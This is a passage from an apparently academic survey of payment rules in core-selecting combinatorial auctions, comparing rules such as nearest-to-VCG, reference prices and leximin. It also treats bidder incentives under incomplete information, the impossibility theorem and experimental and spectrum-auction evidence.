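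The same thing happens on the seller's side. When one seller owns both houses, the total value is 17 and the Lorenz-dominant division gives the seller and the two buyers 5.67 each. If each house has its own seller, every core outcome splits 10 between buyer 1 and the owner of house A, and 7 between buyer 2 and the owner of house B. The most equal split gives each member of the first pair 5 and each member of the second 3.5, so the sellers get 8.5 between them. If one owner then bought the other's house, the sellers' joint payoff would fall by almost 3, although the houses, the buyers and their values would be the same. The midpoint gives the sellers' side 9 in both cases.

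## Choosing among bidder-optimal outcomes

An auctioneer who charges the winners no more than the rival offers require still has to decide how much each winner pays. In the five-bidder example, bidders 1 and 2 must pay 60 between them, and either could pay anything from 20 to 40. Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, mention experiments modelled on real sales in which the lowest core revenue was about ten times the VCG revenue. The choice of payment rule could then have shifted as much as 90% of the payments from one winner to another.

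### Minimum revenue

Day and Raghavan's rule charges the winners the lowest total the core allows, which also minimizes the sum of what they could gain by misreporting.

In the earlier auction with three winners, where both losing bidders need item A, the rule gives payoffs of (0, 10, 10). Cheng and colleagues consider such outcomes unfair, because bidder 1 gets a payoff of zero although other core outcomes would give it a positive one. They prove that in an auction with k winners, this can happen to as many as k − 2 winners.

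They also point out that the unlucky winner has a reason to bid less. If bidder 1 bids 5 instead of 10, the auctioneer cannot charge it more than 5, so the other two winners must pay 5 each to beat their rivals. Bidder 1 gains 5, and the seller's revenue rises from 10 to 15.

In the five-bidder example, every bidder-optimal outcome has the same revenue, so the rule does not determine how much each winner pays. The auctioneer needs a second criterion.

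### The point nearest to the VCG prices

Day and Cramton supplied the criterion that regulators have used most, in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2012). Among the core prices with the lowest total, the auctioneer picks the list closest to the VCG prices, which means the one that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left(p_i - p_i^{\text{VCG}}\right)^2 .$$

With two winners, this splits the shortfall equally. The VCG prices of 20 and 20 total 20 less than bidder 3's offer, so each winner pays 10 more, for prices of (30, 30).

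With more winners, splitting the shortfall equally may break another core constraint. In an example from Prasad and colleagues, three winners each bid 20 for one item. Rivals bid 10 for each single item, 28 for the first two items, 26 for the first and third, 23 for the second and third, and 41 for all three. The VCG prices are 10 each and total 30, which is 11 less than the rival bid for all three. If the winners split the 11 equally, each pays 13.67, but the first two then pay only 27.33 in total, less than the rival bid of 28. The prices closest to VCG that satisfy every constraint are 14, 14 and 13.

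The auctioneer can compute these prices by adding a quadratic program to each round of core constraint generation. The program finds the closest prices among those with the lowest total.

The intuition behind the rule is that VCG prices make truthful bidding a best strategy, so prices close to them should leave little to gain from a false bid. Erdil and Klemperer find this unconvincing. The bidders' possible gains from false bids have the same sum at all minimum-revenue prices (20 everywhere on the slanted edge in the five-bidder example), so moving closer to the VCG prices does not reduce it. And if distance from the VCG prices were the right measure, there would be no reason to insist on minimum revenue first. In the auction with three winners, where the VCG prices are all zero, the closest core prices are (6.67, 3.33, 3.33), which raise 13.33 rather than the minimum of 10. In a later chapter,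 Erdil and Klemperer (2017) still describe the theoretical justification for the usual rule as weak.

### When a higher bid lowers the price

A winner's bids do not affect its own VCG price, but can affect other winners' VCG prices. Under the nearest-to-VCG rule, a winner can therefore change what it pays by changing another winner's VCG price. *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (Bosshard, Wang and Seuken, 2022) shows that this sometimes lets a winner pay less by bidding more.

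Their first example has two items. Bidder 1 bids 4 for the first item. Bidder 2 bids 4 for the second and 5 for the pair. Bidder 3 bids 2 for either item and 6 for the pair. Bidders 1 and 2 win and must pay a total of 6 to beat bidder 3.

| Bidder 2's bid for the pair | VCG price of bidder 1 | VCG price of bidder 2 | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

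If bidder 2 raises its bid for a package it does not win, bidder 1 appears to displace more value. This reduces the shortfall, so bidder 2 pays 0.5 instead of 1 for its half.

In their second example, a bidder wants only one package and still pays less by bidding more for it. Eleven bidders compete for six items, and bidders 1 to 6 win one item each. When bidder 3 raises its winning bid from 4 to 5, its price falls from 37/12 to 36/12, while total revenue stays at 9.5. The minimum-revenue prices form a line, along which the prices of bidders 1 and 3 rise and fall together. Bidder 3's higher bid lowers bidder 1's VCG price from 2 to 1, so the point on the line closest to the VCG prices moves towards a lower price for both.

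The saving in the second example is tiny, and a bidder would have to know all the other bids to find it. The first example is more worrying in practice because regulators sell spectrum through combinatorial clock auctions, in which prices first rise over several rounds and bidders then submit sealed bids for packages. Activity rules require the sealed bids to be consistent with the bidder's earlier demand. Bosshard and colleagues suspect that a bidder could use extra high bids to get around these rules, since they would show strong demand without raising the price it expects to pay.

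The paper also claimed that two other core-selecting rules, the proportional rule and the proxy rule, never reward a higher bid in this way, but Bosshard and colleagues have since added a correction saying that this claim is wrong. *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022) defines both rules. The proportional rule charges every winner the same fraction of its bid, which gives prices of 22.5 and 37.5 in the five-bidder example. The proxy rule splits the total payment equally among the winners, so each pays 30. A pay-your-bid auction never rewards a higher bid in this way, since each winner pays exactly what it bid.

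### Reference prices

Erdil and Klemperer want to make each winner's price depend as little as possible on its own bid. They argue that the incentive to make small changes in bids matters more than the largest possible gain from underbidding. To get the largest gain, a winner has to bid almost as low as it can without losing, so it could lose the goods by slightly misjudging the other bids. A small cut almost always lowers the price a little, and in the rare case where it makes the bidder lose the auction, the bidder gives up a profit no larger than the cut.

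Suppose bidder 1 bids 50 for one licence, bidder 2 bids 40 for another, and bidder 3 bids 60 for the pair. The VCG prices are 20 and 10, so the nearest-to-VCG rule charges 35 and 25. If bidder 1 bids 49 instead, bidder 2's VCG price rises to 11 and bidder 1 pays 34.5. Either winner can lower its payment this way, by half the amount of any small cut in its bid.

Under a reference rule, the auctioneer sets reference prices without using the winners' bids, though it may use the losing bids. It then charges the minimum-revenue prices closest to those reference prices. In this example, it could set the reference price for each licence at half of bidder 3's offer. Both winners would then pay 30, and slightly lowering either winner's bid would not change the outcome.

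If a winner bids less than its reference price, it pays its bid, and the other winner pays the rest. With bids of 50 and 20, bidder 2 pays 20 and bidder 1 pays 40. Bidder 2 then saves the full amount of any small cut in its bid, while bidder 1 saves nothing from a small cut in its own. The two winners' savings per unit cut add up to either 0 or 1 under this rule, and always to 1 under the nearest-to-VCG rule.

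Erdil and Klemperer extend the result to sales of two items with any number of bidders who each want the first item, the second item or the pair. They prove that some reference rule always has a sum no higher than the nearest-to-VCG rule's, and that its sum is lower for some bids. Winners can still gain from large changes to their bids. With bids of 50 and 40, their largest possible gains add up to 30 under both rules.

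The choice of reference prices also involves a judgement about fairness. If the two licences are identical, the nearest-to-VCG rule makes bidder 1 pay 10 more than bidder 2. Erdil and Klemperer suggest that a regulator who objects to this can use a reference rule that keeps the prices of identical packages as close to equal as possible. However, equal prices give the winners payoffs of 20 and 10, while the nearest-to-VCG prices give both 15. When two winners have different values, the regulator can equalize their prices or their gains, but not both.

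The same issue arises when the auctioneer uses zero as everyone's reference price, which also brings prices as close together as the core allows. In Day and Cramton's simulations with up to 100 bids, the nearest-to-VCG rule divided the extra payments more evenly between high and low bidders than the zero reference did. Prasad and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250 to 1,000 bids and found little difference between the two rules.

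### Leximin

Cheng and colleagues propose to equalize gains directly. Their leximin rule picks the core outcome that gives the worst-off winner as much as possible, then the second-worst-off, and so on. They prove that exactly one such outcome always exists and that it is bidder-optimal.

In the five-bidder example, bidder 1 can get at most 40, which leaves 60 for bidder 2. The leximin prices are therefore 20 and 40. In the auction with three winners, the payoffs are (5, 5, 5).

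| Rule | Prices, five bidders | Payoffs, five bidders | Prices, three winners | Payoffs, three winners | Revenue, three winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue, then nearest to VCG | 30, 30 | 30, 70 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Core prices nearest to VCG | 30, 30 | 30, 70 | 6.67, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.33, 6.67, 6.67 | 13.33 |
| Proportional to bids | 22.5, 37.5 | 37.5, 62.5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
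| Leximin | 20, 40 | 40, 60 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |

The leximin outcome can be computed exactly with a version of water-filling that replaces the binary search. In the five-bidder example, after finding the efficient allocation, the auctioneer proceeds as follows:

1. It cuts the winners' bids to zero and finds that the losing bidders offer 60. The winners can therefore gain at most 100 in total, or 50 each.
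2. It reduces each winner's bid by 50. Bidders 2 and 4 now total 70, although the seller would receive only 60. Bidder 1 is the only winner missing from this group, so its payoff must come down by 10, to 40, and it stops there.
3. Bidder 2 continues alone. The limit of 100 from step 1 leaves it 60, and another run confirms that no group offers more.

This takes four winner-determination calls, including the one that finds the efficient allocation, compared with 18 for the approximate method with ε = 1. With k winners, the exact method needs at most k(k + 1)/2 + 1 calls. Cheng and colleagues timed it on six types of simulated auctions with 64 items and 1,000 bids. In every type, it was faster on average than the methods for finding minimum-revenue prices.

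#### What equality costs the winners

With three winners, leximin raises the seller's revenue from 10 to 15 and cuts the winners' total payoff from 20 to 15. Bidder 1 gains 5, and the other two lose 5 each.

Cheng and colleagues work out how bad this can get. If the bids are truthful, each of the k winners gets at least 1/k of the most it could get in any core outcome. The limit is reached when ten winners each bid 10 and a single rival offers 90 for everything they win. Any one winner could keep 10, but leximin gives each of them 1. The winners' total payoff is at least

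$$\frac{4}{k + 2 + (k \bmod 2)/k}$$

of the total at minimum revenue, where k mod 2 is 1 if k is odd and 0 if it is even. With two winners the fraction is 1, so leximin costs them nothing as a group. With three it is 3/4, which is exactly the ratio of 15 to 20 in the example.

With ten winners the fraction is only a third, and the following auction reaches it. Ten winners each bid 10 for a different item, and six losing bidders each bid 40 for a package of five of these items. Four of the items are in all six packages, and the fifth item in each package is a different one of the other six.

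| Rule | Winners of the four shared items pay | The other six winners pay | Winners' total payoff | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue | 10 each | 0 each | 60 | 40 |
| Leximin | 8 each | 8 each | 20 | 80 |

Leximin gives each of the ten winners a payoff of 2. Otherwise, four of them would get nothing and six would get 10 each. The seller collects twice as much under leximin, although no rival offer has changed.

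The cost was much smaller in Cheng and colleagues' simulations, which used 300 auctions generated to resemble real markets and treated the bids as true values. About 32% of winners got a payoff of zero under the nearest-to-VCG rule, compared with 1.69% under leximin. The share under VCG was also 1.69%, so these winners could not have gained anything in any core outcome. Leximin lowered the winners' total payoff by about 15%, from 174 to 147, but raised the seller's revenue by only about 0.2%, because competition was strong and winners kept little of the value under any rule.

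Counting the seller as a party does not settle whether bidder payoffs of (0, 10, 10) or (5, 5, 5) are fairer. The core in this auction has no Lorenz-dominant division. Payoffs of (5, 5, 5) give the most to the worst-off party, but (4, 6, 6), with 14 for the seller, gives the three worst-off parties a total of 16 instead of 15.

#### Equal gains according to the bids

Leximin compares the payoffs that the bids imply, so a bidder can make itself look worse off by bidding less. The table shows what bidder 2 pays for B in the five-bidder example as it lowers its bid and the other bids stay the same. The reference rule uses reference prices of 30 and 30.

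| Bidder 2's bid | Nearest to VCG | Reference prices | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 25 | 20 |

Under leximin, bidder 2 can lower its price to 20, the lowest the core allows, by bidding 40. This carries little risk, because 40 is twice the bid of its only rival for B alone. Under the other two rules, it would have to bid close to 20 to pay 20. The two winners' possible gains add up to 20 under all three rules, but leximin gives all of that to bidder 2 and makes it easier to get. A leximin auction may therefore have a less equal outcome than it appears to if bidders with high values bid below them.

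### Two searches for a better rule

Researchers have also used computers to search for good rules, testing many of them against bidders who respond strategically. Both searches below look for approximate equilibria in which bidders know their own values but only the probabilities of others' values.

Lubin, Bünz and Seuken (2015), in *New Core-Selecting Payment Rules with Better Fairness and Incentive Properties*, compared 85 rules, 75 of them new, and measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. They found that the nearest-to-VCG rule gives bidders large incentives to misreport and unfairly favours larger bidders in dividing payoffs. They recommend a new rule that also starts from the VCG prices but weights the bidders differently. They found that it performs about as well as the nearest-to-VCG rule on efficiency and revenue, and clearly better on fairness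 and incentives.

The same three researchers later ran a larger search in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*. Every rule in it picks the minimum-revenue prices that minimize

$$\sum_i \frac{(p_i - r_i)^2}{w_i^{\,a}}$$

where r is a list of reference prices, w a list of weights and a a number that strengthens or weakens the effect of the weights. A bidder with a larger weight can end up further from its reference price. Combining six kinds of reference price, eleven kinds of weight and six values of a gives 366 different rules, since a has no effect when the weights are equal.

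In the five-bidder example, with the VCG prices as reference and a = 1, the winners share the shortfall of 20 in proportion to their weights. If the weights are the bids, bidder 1 pays 27.5 and bidder 2 pays 32.5. If the weights are one divided by the bids, bidder 1 pays 32.5 and bidder 2 pays 27.5. If the weights are the bids and a = 5, bidder 2 pays almost all of the shortfall, and the prices are about 21.4 for bidder 1 and 38.6 for bidder 2.

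The researchers tested all the rules in 29 versions of a market with two items and three bidders, and a few of them in a market with eight items and six bidders. They scored each rule by its average improvement over the nearest-to-VCG rule in efficiency, revenue and closeness to truthful bidding. The best rule improved efficiency by about 0.9%, revenue by 6.6% and closeness to truthful bidding by 17%. The rule that uses one divided by the bids came ninth, and the one with the bids as weights and a = 5 came last. In the larger market, the simple rule of choosing the minimum-revenue prices closest to zero did best.

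The successful rules all give bidders with high values more reason to bid truthfully than the nearest-to-VCG rule does. The researchers explain that such auctions go wrong when two bidders who each want one item should win together but bid too low and lose to a bidder who wants both. The two bidders are more likely to have high values when they should win, so it matters most that bidders with high values do not cut their bids. These bidders gain little from cutting their bids if the rule keeps their prices close to the VCG prices.

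The two searches therefore conflict on fairness, since the first criticizes the nearest-to-VCG rule for favouring large bidders and the second recommends rules that favour them even more. The second study did not score fairness, and it acknowledges that shifting the benefit to bidders with large values may seem unfair.

### Rules in spectrum auctions

According to Bosshard and colleagues, governments have used the nearest-to-VCG rule in more than ten spectrum auctions, which raised over $20 billion. Erdil and Klemperer mention that the United States also planned a core-selecting auction of airport landing slots but cancelled it.

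Canada and Australia have used a weighted version of the rule. In Canada's 2019 auction, each winner's weight was the total reserve price of the licences it won, so winners of more valuable spectrum paid a larger part of the shortfall. If the five-bidder auction had reserve prices of 5 for A and 15 for B, the winners would pay 25 and 35. The main argument for these weights is that bidders cannot manipulate them. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* tested these weights in its larger market, without enforcing the reserve prices, and found almost no difference from the unweighted rule.

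In the DeKalb and Kenosha frequency assignments, a core outcome would have required T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular to pay about $237,000 together, and the choice of rule would have determined how they split it.

| Rule | T-Mobile pays | U.S. Cellular pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to VCG | $118,500 | $118,500 |
| Proportional to bids | $68,000 | $169,000 |
| Leximin | $0 | $237,000 |

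## When bidders do not know each other's values

In the truncation equilibria, each winner knows exactly how low it can bid and still win. A real bidder knows its own values but has only a rough idea of the others', so it has to weigh the money it saves by bidding less against the chance of losing.

Game theorists describe this situation with Bayesian equilibrium. Each bidder knows its own value and the probabilities of the other bidders' values. A bidder's strategy is a rule that sets a bid for every value it might have. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if no bidder could raise its average payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

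### Two local bidders and a global bidder

Most of the research uses one small model. Local bidder 1 wants only item A, local bidder 2 wants only item B, and a global bidder wants both or nothing. In the standard version, the three values are independent, with each local value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the global value drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. An efficient auction then gives the items to the local bidders half the time.

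The global bidder has no reason to misreport under a minimum-revenue core rule. If it wins, it pays the sum of the two local bids, which it cannot influence. If the local bidders win, together they must pay the global bidder's bid, and each would like the other to pay more of it.

*On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* (Goeree and Lien, 2016) works out how the local bidders bid under the nearest-VCG rule. Suppose bidder 1 considers raising its bid b₁ by a small amount ε.

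- The higher bid wins some auctions that bidder 1 would have lost, namely those where the global bid exceeds the two local bids by less than ε. This happens with probability ε/2. Bidder 1 then has to pay about its full bid, so it gains v₁ − b₁.
- In auctions that bidder 1 would have won anyway, the higher bid can lower bidder 2's VCG price, and bidder 1's price then rises by ε/2. This happens when the global bid lies between b₁ and b₁ + b₂, which has probability b₂/2.

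At the best bid the two effects balance on average, so

$$v_1 - b_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E[b_2].$$

Bidder 1 therefore cuts its bid by half of what it expects bidder 2 to bid, whatever its value. If both local bidders make the same cut α, the average bid is (1 − α)²/2, so α = (1 − α)²/4, which gives α = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. A local bidder with a value below 0.17 bids zero.

Suppose the local values are 0.6 and 0.5 and the global value is 1.

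| | VCG | Nearest to VCG |
|---|---|---|
| Local bids | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.43 and 0.33 |
| Winner | local bidders | global bidder |
| Value created | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Revenue | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Most that the seller and the losers could gain by trading | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Under VCG, the seller receives 0.10 less than the global bidder would pay. The core-selecting auction sells to the side that values the items less, raises less money than VCG, and produces an outcome further from the core of the true values.

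Goeree and Lien find the same pattern on average. The nearest-VCG rule achieves 98% of VCG's efficiency and 91% of its revenue, and its outcomes lie 26% further from the true core than VCG's. Shading causes the whole shortfall in revenue. If the local bidders bid truthfully, the rule would raise about 0.71 on average, compared with 0.58 under VCG. With equilibrium bids it raises 0.53, and the local bidders win about a third of the auctions instead of half.

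### The impossibility theorem

Goeree and Lien prove that if an auction's equilibrium outcome is always in the core defined by the bidders' true values, every participant's payoff is the same as under VCG. So if the VCG outcome can fall outside the core, no auction, whatever its payment rule, always reaches the core in equilibrium.

The theorem has four main premises:

1. Bidders care only about what they win and what they pay.
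2. Their private values are independent of one another.
3. Each bidder's possible values form a continuous range, which includes the possibility that it places no value on the goods.
4. They play a Bayesian equilibrium.

The proof combines a cap on each bidder's payoff with an average. No core outcome gives a bidder more than its VCG payoff, so neither does an auction that always reaches the core.

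The average follows from payoff equivalence. If a bidder wants one package and its value for that package rises by a small amount δ, it can keep its bid and gain δ more whenever it wins. In equilibrium, its expected payoff therefore rises with its value at a rate equal to its probability of winning. Every core outcome is efficient, so the bidder has the same probability of winning as under VCG, and its expected payoffs in the two auctions can differ only by a constant. The constant is zero because a bidder that places no value on the goods has a payoff of zero in either auction.

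The bidder's payoff thus never exceeds its VCG payoff and equals it on average, so the two must be equal in practically every case. The seller's revenue is then the same as under VCG.

In the standard model, the VCG outcome is outside the core whenever the local bidders should win, because their VCG prices add up to less than the global bid. Every auction therefore produces an outcome outside the true core for some values.

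The theorem also restricts auctions of substitutes, where the VCG outcome is in the core. Market-clearing item prices always give a core outcome, so an auction that always reached them in equilibrium would have to charge VCG prices. But in the earlier example with two identical items, buyer 1 pays at least 8 at market-clearing prices and only 4 under VCG. So no auction can guarantee market-clearing prices in equilibrium whenever the items are substitutes.

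The theorem does not affect the revealed core, which depends only on the bids. In the example above, the global bidder pays 0.76, and no group of bidders offered more, although the local bidders value the items at 1.10. The regulator can therefore still defend the result against complaints, but it cannot show that the items went to the bidders who value them most.

The theorem also does not apply to the full-information equilibria, because bidders there know each other's values. Two other ways to avoid it are to drop the premise that values are independent or the premise that a bidder might place no value on the goods.

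### When the local bidders have similar values

Two regional phone companies may value spectrum similarly because they run similar businesses. Ausubel and Baranov (2010), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, add this to the model by giving the two local bidders the same value with probability γ and independent values otherwise. Neither bidder knows which case applies when it bids.

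They compare VCG with several core-selecting rules, including the nearest-VCG, proxy and nearest-bid rules. The proxy rule splits the payment equally unless that would charge a winner more than its bid. The nearest-bid rule chooses the minimum-revenue prices closest to the bids. In the two-item model, it gives each local winner the same discount from its bid, as long as no price falls below zero.

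The best way to shade a bid depends on the rule. Under the proxy rule, cutting its bid lowers a local bidder's price only if the bid is less than half the global bid, in which case its partner has to make up the difference. Bidders with low values are often in this position, but those with high values rarely are. The table shows the equilibrium bids when the values are independent.

| Value | Nearest to VCG | Proxy | Nearest to the bids |
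|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

If the local bidders' values are always identical, truthful bidding is an equilibrium under the proxy rule, because neither expects to be the lower bidder and so neither can reduce its price by cutting its bid slightly. With the same values, the local bidders bid two thirds of their values under the nearest-VCG rule and half under the nearest-bid rule. These bids give the following averages.

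| Rule | Revenue, independent values | Revenue, identical values | Efficient sales, independent values | Efficient sales, identical values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.58 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Proxy | 0.54 | 0.67 | 87% | 100% |
| Nearest to VCG | 0.53 | 0.52 | 84% | 83% |
| Nearest to the bids | 0.50 | 0.42 | 81% | 75% |

Ausubel and Baranov report that with independent values, VCG raises 9% more revenue than the best core-selecting rule and is 15% more efficient. The 15% matches the ratio of how often each rule sells efficiently, 100% of the time for VCG and 87% for the core-selecting rule. Measured by value created, the core-selecting rule loses only about 2%, because when the wrong side wins, the two sides' values are usually close. With identical values, the proxy rule raises 33% more revenue than VCG and is just as efficient.

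It also always reaches the core of the true values, which the theorem rules out when values are independent. For uniform values, the proxy rule earns more revenue than VCG once the local bidders' values coincide in roughly 28% of auctions. Ausubel and Baranov think substantial correlation is likely in spectrum auctions, and conclude that there may be good reasons to choose a core-selecting auction.

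The result depends heavily on the payment rule. Baranov writes in *Essays on Package Auctions* that the revenue and efficiency of core-selecting auctions improve as correlation increases, but in the table this is true only of the proxy rule. Under the nearest-VCG rule, which regulators use, revenue falls as correlation increases, though more slowly than under VCG.

The comparison also considers only equilibria in which both local bidders follow the same strategy. Suppose both have the value v and bidder 2 bids truthfully under the proxy rule. If bidder 1 is truthful too, the local bidders win whenever the global value is below 2v, and bidder 1's average payoff is v²/2. If bidder 1 bids zero, it gets item A free whenever bidder 2 alone beats the global bidder, and its average payoff is the same. Truthful bidding is also bidder 2's best reply to a zero bid. So there is another equilibrium,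 in which one local bidder bids zero and the other pays the full price when they win. Average revenue is then 0.42, less than under VCG.

### Bidding nothing

Sano (2012), in *Non-bidding equilibrium in an ascending core-selecting auction*, finds the same behaviour when prices rise step by step. The model has two identical items, two small bidders who want one each and a large bidder who wants both. The large bidder bids truthfully, but in equilibrium one small bidder stops bidding at the start.

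If the small bidders' values are 0.6 and 0.5 and the large bidder's is 0.4, the small bidder who stops bidding gets an item free and the other pays 0.4. If the large bidder's value is 0.7, neither small bidder can beat it alone, so the large bidder wins both items even though the small bidders together value them at 1.1.

Sano's *Improving Efficiency Using Reserve Prices* also studies the proxy auction. Local bidders with high values bid almost truthfully, and those with low values bid zero. A reserve price for local bidders improves efficiency, even though reserve prices usually reduce it by leaving goods unsold. A local bidder that wants to win must then bid at least the reserve price and can no longer leave the whole payment to its partner.

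Another remedy is to add a second round of bidding. *A core-selecting auction for portfolio's packages* (2022) extends the nearest-VCG rule to a two-round auction of investment portfolios and finds that the additional round weakens the incentive to free-ride.

### Bidding too much

Goeree and Lien let bidders bid only on packages they want. Ott and Beck object that earlier studies with private values ruled out overbidding by restricting bids in this way, and they instead let bidders bid any amount on any package.

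The restriction matters because a winner can sometimes lower its nearest-VCG price by bidding more for a package it does not win. Suppose the local bidders bid 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the global bidder bids 1 for the pair. If local bidder 1 also bids 1.05 for the pair, although it has no use for B, it still wins only A but pays 0.025 less.

If bidder 2 had bid only 0.4, bidder 1 would have won the pair and paid 1 for goods worth 0.6 to it. A bidder therefore needs to know a lot about the other bids before this is worth trying. Perschak (2015), in *Overbidding Strategies in Combinatorial Auctions*, likewise notes Beck and Ott's finding that the amount of information bidders have is important.

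### Laboratory evidence

A laboratory experiment used the model with two local bidders and one global bidder to compare four payment rules: first-price, VCG, nearest-VCG and a reference rule. The first-price auction raised the most revenue with no loss of efficiency. VCG performed worst, and the two core-selecting rules, nearest-VCG and the reference rule, came in between.

This ranking contradicts the equilibrium for independent values, in which VCG raises more revenue than the nearest-VCG rule. The participants did not follow their equilibrium strategies. They often bid more than their values under all four rules, including VCG, where this never helps, and they avoided bids at the ends of the allowed range. In equilibrium, local bidders with low values bid zero under the core-selecting rules, so the theory probably overstates how often real bidders free-ride completely. Some of the bidding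 under VCG also looked collusive.

The experiment tested people in a simple auction, and a phone company with auction advisers may bid differently. Still, the result weakens the case for choosing VCG for its predicted revenue.

### Bidding against the worst case

Bayesian equilibrium assumes that bidders can put probabilities on each other's values. A company bidding in a single large auction may have only a range in mind for those values. Nguyen and Pekeč's *Robust Bidding Policies* studies a bidder that knows bounds on its rivals' bids and wants the highest payoff it can guarantee.

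A bidder that wants only one package does best in a core-selecting auction by bidding the lowest amount that is certain to win. In the five-bidder example, suppose bidder 1, who values A at 60, expects bidder 2 to bid between 30 and 100 for B, bidder 3 to bid at most 60 for the pair, and bidders 4 and 5 to bid at most 20 each. Bidder 1 should bid 30, since that bid wins even if bidder 2 bids only 30 and bidder 3 bids 60. If bidder 1 valued A at only 25, it could not guarantee a win without risking paying more than 25, and a bid of zero would be as good as any other.

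As long as the rivals' bids stay within the limits, this policy earns a bidder at least as much as truthful bidding. But the limits have to allow for rivals shading their bids too. Otherwise bidders 1 and 2 may both bid 20 and lose to bidder 3, as they do when each assumes the others bid truthfully.

Bidding the lowest amount that guarantees a win is not always best for a bidder who wants one of two packages. Nguyen and Pekeč do not try to predict the outcome when everyone bids this way, because even a first-price auction of one item then has many equilibria.

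### Truthful auctions with a revenue guarantee

A designer who wants truthful bids can give up the core and ask for revenue close to what the core would bring. *Core-competitive Auctions* calls a truthful auction α-core-competitive if its revenue is always at least 1/α of the lowest core revenue:

$$\text{revenue} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\times\,\text{lowest core revenue} \quad \text{for all values.}$$

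The paper applies this to an advertising space that fits either one image or up to k text advertisements. The image advertiser is the global bidder, and the text advertisers are the local bidders.

The auction first calculates the most it could raise by selling text advertisements at a single price. If the text values are 12, 6, 4 and 3, this is 12, whether it sells one at 12, two at 6, three at 4 or four at 3. The image wins if its value is at least √(ln k) times that amount. Otherwise the auction sells to the largest group of top text bidders for which the number of bidders times the lowest value among them is at least the image's value divided by √(ln k). Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so truthful bidding is a best strategy.

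With two text advertisements and an image, each worth 1, VCG raises nothing. A simpler version of this auction, without the factor √(ln k), charges the text advertisers ½ each, so the seller gets the full core revenue of 1. A text advertiser can no longer rely on the other's bid to beat the image, because the auction compares the image's bid with the revenue it could raise by charging the text advertisers equal prices.

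The auction can pick the wrong winner, though. If the image advertisement is worth 20 and the text advertisements are worth 12, 6, 4 and 3, the text advertisements should win because they are worth 25 together. But the image wins because 20 is more than √(ln 4) times 12, which is 14.1. Its buyer pays 14.1, while the lowest core revenue is 20.

The paper proves that this auction is core-competitive with a factor that grows like √(ln k). No deterministic truthful auction can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it treats bidders of the same kind alike and never leaves a winner worse off when a loser lowers its bid. A randomized auction improves the factor to the order of ln ln k, which is also the best possible. It does so partly by sometimes leaving the space empty when the image's value is high. For k = 1,000 text advertisements, √(ln k) is about 2.6 and ln ln k is about 1.9,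 ignoring constant factors.

Prasad and colleagues object that such auctions sacrifice efficiency, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a core outcome.

### Using what the auctioneer already knows

Weakest-type prices are the other way to avoid the theorem. They rely on what the auctioneer knows about the bidders' lowest plausible values, whereas Goeree and Lien's proof assumes that bidders might place no value on the goods.

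When the weakest-type prices are outside the core, Prasad and colleagues choose the lowest-revenue core prices that charge every bidder at least its weakest-type price. They prove that this choice minimizes the bidders' total possible gain from misreporting.

In the earlier auction, three winners each bid 20 for one item, and the nearest-VCG prices are 14, 14 and 13. Suppose the auctioneer knows that winner 2's value is at least 17 and winner 3's at least 15.

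| Prices | Winner 1 | Winner 2 | Winner 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Core, nearest to VCG | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| Weakest-type | 10 | 17 | 15 | 42 |
| Core, nearest to weakest-type | 11 | 17 | 15 | 43 |

At the weakest-type prices, winners 1 and 2 together pay 27 for items that a rival bid 28 for, and winners 1 and 3 together pay 25 for items that another rival bid 26 for. Raising winner 1's price by 1 satisfies both rivals. The winners' possible gains from misreporting then total 1, compared with 11 if the auctioneer knew nothing about the bidders' values beforehand and charged the usual core prices.

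To find a weakest-type price, the auctioneer must search the values consistent with what it knows for the ones that add least to the total. Prasad and colleagues do this by adding constraints step by step, much as in core constraint generation. In one set of simulated auctions, the longest run took about 1,900 seconds, roughly three times as long as the slowest VCG calculation.

Their main experiment used 600 simulated auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250 to 1,000 bids. The auctioneer had between one and sixteen randomly generated facts about each bidder. Each fact was a lower limit on a weighted sum of the bidder's values, set between half and all of the true sum. The more facts the auctioneer had, the less bidders could gain by misreporting. With sixteen facts per bidder, the new rules closed almost half the gap between the lowest core revenue and the total value of the goods.

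This knowledge rarely made truthful bidding a best strategy where VCG prices had been outside the core. With one fact per bidder, the weakest-type prices were in the core and the VCG prices were not in 2% of auctions. With sixteen facts per bidder, that share rose to 4.2%.

In 7.5% of the simulated auctions, the VCG prices were zero and in the core, so every minimum-revenue rule would have given the goods away. Weakest-type prices can raise money in these cases, as the Lorenz-dominant division would. They are also easier to collect, because a buyer cannot lower them by understating its value. But the seller's share depends on how much the seller knows about each buyer, and winners it knows more about tend to pay more of the total.

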